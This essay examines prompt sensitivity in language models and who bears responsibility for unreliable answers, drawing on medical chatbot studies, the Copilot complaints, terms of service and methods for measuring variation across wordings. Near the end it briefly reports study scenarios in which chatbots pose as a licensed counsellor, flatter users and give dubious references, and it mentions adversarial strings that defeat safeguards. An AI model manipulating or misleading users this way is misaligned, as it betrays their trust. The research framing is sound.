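# Prompt Sensitivity in Language Models and Who Is Responsible for Reliable Answers

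## Why wording matters and who could be responsible

A large language model is a program that receives text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The text a model receives, called the prompt, includes the user's request and any instructions a company has added, which the user usually does not see. Prompt sensitivity means that a model's answers, or their accuracy, change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. The effect became widely known through GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its scores varied with the phrasing of a task and the order of the examples in the prompt. Later models need less careful prompting, but phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools can still affect their answers, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes.

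Prompt sensitivity raises the question of responsibility because an answer that depends on wording can fail a person who asked in an ordinary way. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults and asked what care the patient needed. Three of the four groups consulted a chatbot. Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and can be fatal. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces what they typed. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, attributed these symptoms to a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller. The other participant wrote that the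 worst headache ever had come on suddenly, also mentioned the neck and the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o correctly recommended going to the emergency room.

If the first participant had been a real patient, the advice could have killed them. One might blame the participant for a poor description, OpenAI for the model, or whoever offered a chatbot to people with medical questions. Who is responsible depends largely on what went wrong between the message and the reply.

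### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token and a rare one several. From the whole sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The system then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. It can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most likely token, a method engineers call temperature zero.

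*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on a trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to have a car cleaned. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The study used six phrasings and scored each model by subtracting the log probability of DRIVE as the final answer from that of WALK. Six models favoured WALK in every phrasing, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 means WALK is about nine times as likely as DRIVE, so a system that sampled between the two would still answer correctly about one time in ten. At 13.8, the ratio is around a million to one, and sampling would almost never produce the right answer.

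Every token of the prompt enters this calculation, so any rewording changes the numbers. The change is usually too small to matter, but when two replies are almost equally likely, it can alter the first few words, and the rest of the answer builds on those words. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) adds that, besides stating a task, a prompt influences which task the model infers. Perhaps "terrible headache" pulled GPT-4o towards everyday complaints and "worst headache ever" towards emergencies, but this is a guess. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the experiment, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that nobody knows why such a small change altered the advice so much.

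### Rewording, chance and missing information

The term "prompt sensitivity" is most useful for cases where a change in wording changes the answer even though the meaning stays the same, though people often use it for any unstable answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who types "cancel my subscription" and another who types "end my plan". A system that handles only one of these requests correctly is sensitive to wording. In the paper's tests of 15 models on paraphrased instructions, results differed widely between models. Surprisingly, most models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool returning an error, but many still had trouble with paraphrases.

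A chatbot's answers can vary randomly between runs even when the wording stays the same. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) sent 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots, twice each, in identical words. The two answers agreed on everything that would affect what a patient did for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Agreement includes pairs in which both answers were wrong. The two rounds were about ten days apart, and a company can change its service in that time without notice, so random sampling may not account for all of the disagreement.

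Switching sampling off doesn't remove the variation either. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and still expected variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature.

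An underspecified prompt is a different problem because it leaves out information that a competent reader would need, and rewording alone can't supply it. Another participant in the medical experiment, whose scenario was gallstones, told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. According to The Star, the participant had left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, details that would probably have led to the right diagnosis.

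On average, a gap like that makes answers vary from run to run, but *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that, on a large fraction of incomplete programming tasks, models produced code for the same interpretation of the task every time. A user who repeats the question and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about whether the question was complete.

Researchers can also mistake missing information in a prompt for prompt sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the permitted answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 43.6% with the bare prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across prompts. With the fuller prompts, it averaged 57.0% and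 the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. But fuller prompts often did worse when the task was to sort news articles by topic. Underspecified prompts seem to explain much, but not all, of the sensitivity that earlier researchers measured, at least in small models.

Bean and colleagues present the two headache messages as very similar and the advice as inconsistent. In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2026) points out that the first participant never mentioned that the headache was sudden, and sudden onset is a sign of something very serious. On that reading, the first prompt was underspecified. Lumley is right about the omission, but both messages mentioned a stiff neck, another warning sign. Chance could also have played a part, because each participant received only one reply to their wording. Separating these causes would require sending each message many times,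 then sending the first one again with the word "suddenly" added.

Some failures involve none of this. The six models that favoured WALK in all six phrasings were simply wrong, and steadily so.

### Who can see and change what

Four parties have a stake in an answer, and they differ a great deal in what they can do about it.

| Party | Who this is | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
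| Developer | The organisation that trains a model and offers it | The training data and methods, the model's internal workings, its own test results | Training, default settings, the release or withdrawal of a version |
| Deployer | The organisation that builds the model into a service or uses it in its work | Its own hidden instructions and, usually, the requests and answers | Hidden instructions, the choice of model, connected tools, checks and warnings |
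| User | The person who types the request and receives the answer | The request and the answer | The request, and whether to ask again or check elsewhere |
| Affected third party | Someone the answer affects who took no part, such as a child whose parent asks about a fever | Usually nothing | Nothing |

One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. An airline that builds a booking assistant on one of those models is only a deployer, and it knows little more about the training than its customers do.

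The user's row is short because users can see and control little of the system. Xiao and colleagues tested the chatbots through their ordinary websites and could not see or control the exact model version, the hidden instructions, the routing of requests, the safety configuration or the temperature. A patient using the same websites would have no more access than these researchers did.

Hidden instructions alone can decide whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the car-wash question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same words each time. With one short instruction to reason in a set order, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a further check. When the same instruction was inside a longer prompt of the kind a commercial service uses, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one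 such prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. The paper tested one question on one model, so these results don't show how common the effect is. They do show that a person can ask two services the same question in the same words and get a wrong answer from one and a right answer from the other, even though both use the same model and nothing on the screen explains the difference.

### Capability and reliability

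A company that says its model can diagnose gallstones is making a claim about the model's capability. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, without failure, under stated conditions of use. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities frontier, the hardest kind of task it can perform, from its reliability frontier, the hardest kind it performs consistently without error.

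There can be a wide gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had an agent built on GPT-5 attempt office and web tasks on a computer ten times each. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, so it both succeeded and failed on roughly four tasks in ten. The 78% figure is useful for a demonstration, but it overstates the agent's reliability for someone who has time for only one attempt.

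A model can also fail to apply a fact that it can state when asked directly. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. When the researchers returned to failed cases and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models could often supply it. The researchers chose items that made models fail, so the percentage does not show how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

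"Under stated conditions of use" carries much of the weight in the definition. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows from software engineering the idea of an operational profile, meaning how often each kind of request and wording occurs in actual use. If $P(x)$ is the share of requests that take the form $x$, and $f(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on that form, then the chance of failure on the next request is

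$$\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

In a hypothetical example, a model fails 1% of the time on a textbook phrasing and 40% of the time on a colloquial one. For a nurse who uses the textbook phrasing nine times in ten, the model fails on about 5% of requests. For a patient who uses it three times in ten, the model fails on about 28%. The model and its capability are the same for both, but only the nurse would call it dependable. This is why Zhao holds that a benchmark score, which summarises results on a chosen set of tasks, does not by itself support a claim about reliability for any particular user.

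Rabanser and colleagues studied models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that accuracy had risen quickly but reliability had improved only a little.

### Whose job is a clear request?

One view is that users are responsible for writing clear requests, because only they know what they want and what their circumstances are, and the model has only the text it receives. Prompting guides and terms of service often take this view. There is evidence to support it. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Clearer requests also help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote task instructions to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. However, they worked from the marking scripts,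 so their rewrites show what a very well-informed user could gain. Even with these rewrites, the agent failed at least once on 42% of tasks.

The opposing view is that a system sold for ordinary language must cope with ordinary wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that "Users do not speak in canonical templates"; they paraphrase, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through. People who hold this view also doubt that users can supply the missing information, since a person with no medical training may not know that the speed of a headache's onset matters. Lumley notes that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all learn what to ask a customer who does not know what to mention. Andrew Bean, the lead author of the medical experiment, told the press that the burden of composing the perfect question should not necessarily fall on users, and that chatbots should ask follow-up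 questions. OpenAI replied that it has since retired the model used in the experiment and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. We cannot tell from that ratio how often they still answer without asking.

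## Recognising when responsibility is placed on the user

Companies seldom blame users outright for a wrong answer. More often they publish advice on how to ask, pay for training, or write contracts that require users to check answers, and they can later use any of these to explain a failure. Advice alone doesn't make users responsible for wrong answers, just as a cookbook that tells readers to preheat the oven doesn't make them responsible for a broken thermostat. Responsibility shifts to the user when someone responds to a complaint about a bad answer by blaming the request, without saying what it lacked or showing that a better one would have worked.

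### How prompting became the user's job

In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes his foot had, and it answered two, which seemed to show that the model could not recognise nonsense. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, then added a few examples to the prompt in which a silly question got the reply "yo be real", and GPT-3 began to give that reply to silly questions itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen drew the general lesson in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020) that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, because the prompt may have been bad.

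Branwen's argument is correct about capability. One prompt that works shows that the model has the ability, and no number of failed prompts can rule it out. In the notation of the operational profile, capability needs only one form of request $x$ for which the failure rate $f(x)$ is low, while reliability depends on $f(x)$ across all the forms that people type. Using the argument to answer a complaint about reliability therefore changes the subject. It also makes the product impossible to fault, since a better prompt might always exist.

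After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, finding better prompts became a trade. In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, describes how companies came to need specially trained "prompt engineers" and how marketplaces such as PromptBase sold prompts that were supposed to produce a given result. Developers wrote guides for everyone else. OpenAI warned in its 2023 guide that its models "can't read your mind". Google taught users of its office software to state a persona, a task, the context and a format, and Microsoft taught a similar formula for its Copilot assistant. Anthropic advised people to treat Claude as a brilliant new employee who knows nothing about the company, and to show a prompt to a colleague first, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague would probably confuse Claude too.

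Anthropic's test is a sensible way to catch underspecified prompts, which would confuse a person as well. But it can't catch prompt sensitivity, because Claude may misunderstand a prompt that a colleague understands. A user who gets a bad answer to a request their colleague found clear has still followed the guide.

### The Copilot complaints

The best-known public case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Office programs such as Word and Excel that went on sale to companies in November 2023. In March 2024 Business Insider reported that customers were comparing it unfavourably with ChatGPT, and that some Microsoft employees attributed this to customers not knowing how to use it. According to Quartz's summary of the report, the unnamed employees described the feedback as mostly positive and said that some customers' problems came from running older versions of Office. Microsoft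 did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

Other outlets attributed the view to Microsoft itself when they retold the story. Tech.co did so in its headline, *Microsoft: Copilot Doesn't Suck, Your Prompts Do*, and Windows Central later wrote that Microsoft had dismissed the complaint and blamed poor prompt engineering skills. Judging by Quartz's summary, that goes too far, because the view came from a few employees speaking anonymously and not from the company.

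Microsoft's spending is better evidence of how it saw the problem. An employee told Business Insider that the company had hired a partner firm, BrainStorm, to make videos that teach customers to write prompts, and Windows Central reports that Microsoft later launched a training programme called Copilot Academy. Such training can be useful, and the EU's AI Act also addresses how well staff understand the AI they use. But a company that treats complaints as a training problem has already decided that its users are at fault.

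One of the employees said that when a customer doesn't ask the right question, Copilot still does its best to answer and "can assume things". The employee meant this as a comment on customers' prompts, but it also describes a product that guesses at missing information when it could ask for it, and only Microsoft could change that.

Customers pushed back, and one wrote in *Seeking Insights* (2024), a thread on Microsoft's own forum, that the problems "extend beyond user error". This customer had tried several versions of Office and thought that IT staff, at least, knew how to write a prompt. The comparison with ChatGPT supports the objection up to a point. If the same request works well in one product and badly in another, the request alone can't explain the difference. But Copilot also worked with customers' own emails and meetings, so the two products were not always performing the same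 task. Settling the matter would require running the same prompts on the same material in both products.

### What users agree to

Prompting guides place work on the user before the answer arrives, and terms of service add more afterwards. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree not to rely on any output without independently confirming its accuracy, and they use the service "solely at your own risk". Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, the user likewise "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and bears the sole risk. Google's wording for its NotebookLM research tool is "Carefully evaluate all output", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

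Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both make users responsible for what they type, but those clauses concern rights and legality. Neither contract requires good prompting, so writing a poor prompt doesn't breach it. Users also get no extra protection for prompting well.

The limits on liability follow the same pattern. Anthropic limits its total liability to what the user paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's limit is the same except that it counts twelve months. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120 from Anthropic and $240 from OpenAI, and for someone on a free plan it is $100 from either, whatever the harm. Anthropic also specifically disclaims any warranty of reliability. Both companies acknowledge that some jurisdictions don't allow such limits, so a court may not enforce everything the companies want users to accept. A company that is sued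 can still use the terms to argue that the user misused the product.

Business contracts pass the duty to check a model's output from the provider to the customer. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and suitable. Anthropic has schools accept that responsibility and also requires them to tell their own users that factual claims need independent checking. This leaves the final check to pupils and teachers, who have the least information about the model.

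It is reasonable to ask people to check an answer when checking is easy, as when a programmer can run the code or a traveller can look up the train. But the participant with the terrible headache in the experiment by Bean and colleagues was deciding whether to see a doctor, and would have had to see one to check the answer independently. Anthropic warns that outputs may seem accurate because of their level of detail. The warning is honest, but it is also a reason to doubt that ordinary users can do the checking they have agreed to.

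### Why users might fairly carry some of it

There is a good case for asking users to prompt well, because only they know what the answer is for. A request to summarise a contract could come from a buyer looking for hidden costs or a student learning how contracts work, and the best summary for one would be poor for the other. Similarly, an architect given the brief "a nice house" will either ask questions or design something the client dislikes, and nobody would put all of the blame on the architect. The developer of a general-purpose model also has no fixed list of tasks to test. In a survey by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, discussed below, experts were asked whether certain uses of a chatbot were "unanticipated". One replied that it was hard to say when any use of a general-purpose model could count as unanticipated.

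Users also decide what to ask for and when not to ask at all. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, ethicists at the University of Zurich, give the example of a person who tells a model to summarise the evidence that "climate lockdowns" are necessary and inevitable. The prompt is clear, but it asks for a conclusion presented as a review of evidence. If the person then presents the result as objective, they have misled their readers. Germani and Spitale treat this as one of the clearest grounds for holding a user responsible, regardless of the user's skill.

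The case for holding the user responsible is strongest when the user has the missing information and could be expected to know it matters. It is much weaker when the user would have to guess which of several equivalent wordings a model handles best.

### Whether prompting advice works

It would be easier to fault users for ignoring prompting advice if that advice reliably improved answers. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested popular tips in a series of Prompting Science Reports during 2025. For the first report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. They ran each question 100 times under each prompt, enough to separate an effect of wording from chance. Their comparisons included "please" against "I order you to". Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the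 differences largely cancelled out overall.

The later reports tested other prompting habits. Asking models that don't reason by default to think step by step slightly improved their average performance, but it also made their answers more variable and sometimes led them to get questions wrong that they had been getting right. Reasoning models improved little or not at all and took longer to answer. Offering a tip or making a threat had no significant overall effect, although Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said publicly that models tend to do better under threat. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject generally did not make it more accurate, while telling it that it was a small child tended to make it less accurate. Germani and Spitale, drawing on other research, similarly conclude that the effects of personas vary with the model and task, and that a model told to act as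 a cardiologist does not gain a cardiologist's knowledge.

These findings all concern hard exam questions with one right answer, so a persona might still improve the tone of a letter. The most useful finding for judging blame is that the effects on single questions could be large, but nobody could predict their direction. A user therefore isn't careless for failing to pick the better wording.

Advice to supply missing information has a better record. Results from Pecher and colleagues and from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues show that fuller instructions can raise success rates considerably, though they sometimes lower them. So prompting advice seems to work mainly where it gets people to say more about what they want. But uninformed people also find this kind of advice the hardest to follow. The participant with the headache would not have known from "give more context" which detail to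 add.

| Advice | What the tests found | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite, or give orders | Large effects on single questions, little overall | To guess which tone suits the question |
| Ask for step-by-step thinking | Small average gains in older-style models, little in reasoning models | To know which kind of model is answering |
| Offer tips or make threats | No significant overall effect | Nothing useful |
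| Assign an expert role | Generally no gain in accuracy | Nothing useful for factual questions |
| State the task and what counts as success | Often a clear gain, sometimes a loss | To know what the model needs to be told |

### The objection to prompting itself

Morris would rather eliminate the need for prompting skill than teach it. She argues that prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models and became the public's way of using them more or less by default. It looks like conversation but isn't, because people in conversation use tone and context to work out what the other person means, and ask when they are unsure. A synonym or missing comma that wouldn't confuse a person can confuse a model, and users who have spent their lives talking to people have no reason to expect this.

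One of her weaker examples is the strings of characters that attackers append to a prompt to defeat a model's safeguards, which no ordinary user would type. Her forecast that prompts would soon look like a fad of the early 2020s was premature, since people still mostly type requests to chatbots. But her argument about control has held up well. She points out that the same input may produce different outputs, that companies frequently update their models, and that some systems, including the image generator DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini, have rewritten users' prompts behind the scenes. When a system does this, the user is held responsible for a prompt that the model never received as written.

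Morris also describes what she calls prompt-hacking: researchers try dozens or hundreds of prompts and report the one that worked, often without realising that this distorts their results. Published successes set expectations, so a person who gets a poor answer on the first attempt may blame their own lack of skill, even though the researchers tried dozens or hundreds of prompts to get their result. She proposes moving the work to the system, through menus and templates that show what it can do, or through assistants that ask about the user's preferences before they start.

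In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which a human had limited control over an automated system but took most of the blame for its failure. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took much of the blame even though the control panel had led them to believe a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

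A chatbot user who is told that their prompt was bad can be in a similar position, but the comparison has limits. Elish's operators were trained professionals on duty, while someone asking about a headache is a customer with no training, which if anything makes the blame less fair. The idea also applies only where the person had limited control. It doesn't cover the user who wrote the climate-lockdown prompt, because the model produced what that user requested.

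### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Germani and Spitale argue that responsibility for an output is distributed. Developers answer for the training data, the safeguards and honesty about what the model can't do. Institutions such as hospitals and universities answer for the policies, training and checks around it. Users answer for how they frame a task and what they do with the result, and societies answer for the laws and norms. Germani and Spitale insist that distributing responsibility does not dilute it, and that the shares need not be equal. Each party's duty follows from the kind of influence it has.

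They apply this to a user who tells a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and passes the result off as a fair summary. The user framed the task deceptively, but the model's design also contributes if the model goes along with the framing or invents references. So does an institution that uses such text in important decisions without checking it. All three have failed, and blaming one does not excuse the others. This is a useful corrective to the Copilot argument, in which each side wanted a single culprit.

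They still expect a lot of users. They warn that the idea of prompting as a kind of mastery is "potentially harmful" because it draws effort away from subject knowledge and critical judgement. Yet they also hold that models can't yet be relied on to express uncertainty, so users must draw it out through careful prompting, request competing evidence and verify the references, which also takes considerable skill. They partly concede this difficulty, acknowledging that people who know little about AI may be unable to tell whether such precautions have worked. Where users lack knowledge, they say more of the burden should shift to system design and verification, but they don't specify how much.

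### Whom users blame

Users differ on whether failures start with them or with the tool. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States, 897 of whom had used at least one generative AI tool. Participants read a short scenario, such as asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe, and those whose scenario described no failure were asked what might go wrong. The researchers sorted the responses using a list of known failure types and added types that the list lacked. One addition was "erroneous prompting", defined as giving a prompt that is underspecified or incorrect for a task the tool could plausibly do. Some participants evidently thought that failures can start with the user, but the most common responses concerned the output, with 27.8% mentioning poor or unsatisfactory answers and 26.7% mentioning made-up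 ones.

Participants then answered an open question about who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Governments and regulators came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7% and end users in 11.6%. Participants could name several, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort. The question was about who should act, which is not quite the same as who is to blame. A person can think OpenAI should fix a problem and still feel foolish for having trusted the answer. The sample also leaned towards keen users, 57.4% of whom considered themselves proficient, so it may not reflect people who find prompting difficult.

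In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked about responsibility more directly, though for manipulation by chatbots rather than bad prompts. They interviewed 34 people about 11 scenarios. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it gave a list of dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. A model can't pay compensation or change its own training, so blaming it leaves nobody to put things right, though it may feel natural to do so when the model talks like a person.

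Self-blame was most visible in a scenario where the chatbot flattered the user about their intelligence. Six participants held the user responsible, and one explained that users "just blindly trust" the model. Yet only about half of the participants had noticed that the flattery was manipulative. Disclaimers also had an effect, and one participant said they put the company in "a grey area". The study had only 34 participants, most of them young, so these counts don't show how common such views are. They do suggest that a warning label can make users see a company as less responsible, even before any lawyer relies on it.

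Some participants in Li and colleagues' study thought it was up to users to understand what AI can't do. The researchers thought this might be asking too much when most developers offer so little accessible information about their models' limits, and they warned against "responsibility without power". Other participants wanted more to be done for users, such as clearly disclosing possible harms to everyone who uses AI and teaching people how to use it in school.

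## Measuring how much answers change

A company that blames a bad answer on the user's wording is making a claim that anyone with access to the model can test. If the wording was at fault, other wordings of the same request should succeed more often, by more than luck would explain. One failed conversation can't show this, because it is a single run of a single wording. A proper test has five steps:

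1. Write several wordings of the request.
2. Check that they all mean the same.
3. Send each wording several times, with the same model and settings.
4. Score every answer by the same rule.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from the wording and how much from chance.

The timing of the runs also matters. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, lists changes in a model over time as a separate source of variation that can look like noise. A tester who sends one wording on Monday and another on Friday may be measuring the effect of a software update, so mixing the wordings in one session is safer. Scoring mistakes can also look like changes in the answers, so the measures below depend on accurate scoring.

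### Writing wordings that mean the same

Most researchers have a language model write the prompt wordings because that takes little effort. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?* (2024), used GPT-3.5 to write about 200 versions of the instructions for each of 25 tasks, then read them all. About one version in eight was incoherent or no longer fitted the task. They concluded that manual checking was unnecessary. That may be true for an average over hundreds of versions, but not for someone using five wordings to judge one disputed failure, because a single bad wording could decide the result.

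Automatic filters catch many of the bad rewordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) threw out any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it would hardly test anything. They then asked a model whether both questions called for exactly the same information, and used a separate program to check that each question implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92–98% of cases, depending on the set of questions. One weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the rewordings and judged them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) separates these tasks, using a Google model to rewrite 285 prompts and two models from other companies to check them independently. The final comparison covers 262 prompts.

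Rewording a question can easily change its meaning by accident. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a model replace words with synonyms in multiple-choice exam questions and their answer options. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned it might also hesitate over the new version.

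A rewording can also make a task easier. Rabanser and colleagues give sample rewordings of a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the city. The check should therefore cover difficulty as well as meaning.

How well a result reflects ordinary use also depends on which wordings are tested. Rabanser and colleagues asked for casual messages with abbreviations, fragments and small typing errors, because people write like that. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead trains a model to find rewordings that lead to wrong answers. Even GPT-5 answered some of these rewordings incorrectly. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would run into them.

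### Stable scores can hide unstable answers

Suppose a tester has a score for each wording, meaning the share of questions the model got right. The simplest measure of variation is the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. It depends on the two extreme wordings, and adding more wordings can only make it larger. The standard deviation uses all the scores. For $m$ wordings with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and average $\bar{s}$, it is

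$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w=1}^{m}(s_w-\bar{s})^2}$$

Scores of 70%, 80% and 90% have a spread of 20 points and a standard deviation of about 8.

Someone choosing between models may care more about whether a new wording changes their order. A rank correlation measures this. The version called Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of models and counts the pairs that two wordings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $D$. If there are no ties,

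$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

These measures all start from each wording's total score, which can hide large differences in which questions the model gets wrong. For example, on a test of ten questions with five wordings, A to E, a model might miss questions 1 and 2 with wording A, 3 and 4 with B, and so on up to 9 and 10 with E.

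| Measure | What it means | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each wording | Share of questions answered correctly | 80% for all five |
| Spread | Highest score minus lowest | 0 points |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of a score from the average | 0 points |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between two wordings on the order of several models | 1, if the other models' scores don't change either |
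| Questions with a constant result | Share with the same result under every wording | 0% |
| Questions right under every wording | Share that is safe however a person asks | 0% |
| Questions right under at least one wording | Share the model can answer at all | 100% |

A company could truthfully say that its model scores 80% under every wording of a set of test questions, even if the model gets each question wrong under one of the wordings. Users then couldn't rely on it for any of those questions. Evaluators can notice this only by tracking each question across the wordings. It also helps to separate the questions the model always gets right from those it always gets wrong, since the result is constant for both.

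Real models behave somewhat like this. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that rewording usually changed overall accuracy by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Yet up to 47% of questions got conflicting results across their wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of the original questions right and averaged 73.7% across wordings, but its result changed with the wording on 21% of the questions. Some of these changes were harmless, such as a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know", which counted as a conflict because the graders separated wrong answers from declined ones.

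The same pattern appears in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. The gains and losses cancelled out in the average, but an individual patient could still get a wrong answer because of how the question was worded.

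### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Sampling causes much of the variation between runs, but rounding can still change an answer at temperature zero.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this back to 1,000. Adding another 4 has no effect either. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model needs a vast number of additions for each token, and its chips divide them among many small processors working at once.

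That division can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together. Another user's simultaneous request can therefore change the last digits of the scores behind an answer, which matters only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Rabanser and colleagues list another cause, the changing order in which chips carry out parts of the calculation.

Their own tests show how much variation can remain. They ran each task five times and gave it a consistency score based on $\hat{p}$, the share of runs that succeeded:

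$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The average score was low for all 15 models, including those running at temperature zero. The tasks required many steps, such as searching the web or changing a booking, so a small early difference could grow over the later steps.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

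Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{k} = p^k$$

If a model succeeds nine times in ten, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, and its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is 0.99999999. The GPT-5 computer agent that attempted each task ten times succeeded at least once on 78% of tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on 36% (pass^10). The right figure to report depends on what the system is for.

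The average success rate across a set of tasks isn't enough to calculate pass^k. One agent might succeed nine times in ten on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second 90%. The second agent's failures are also much easier to work around, because users can learn which task not to give it.

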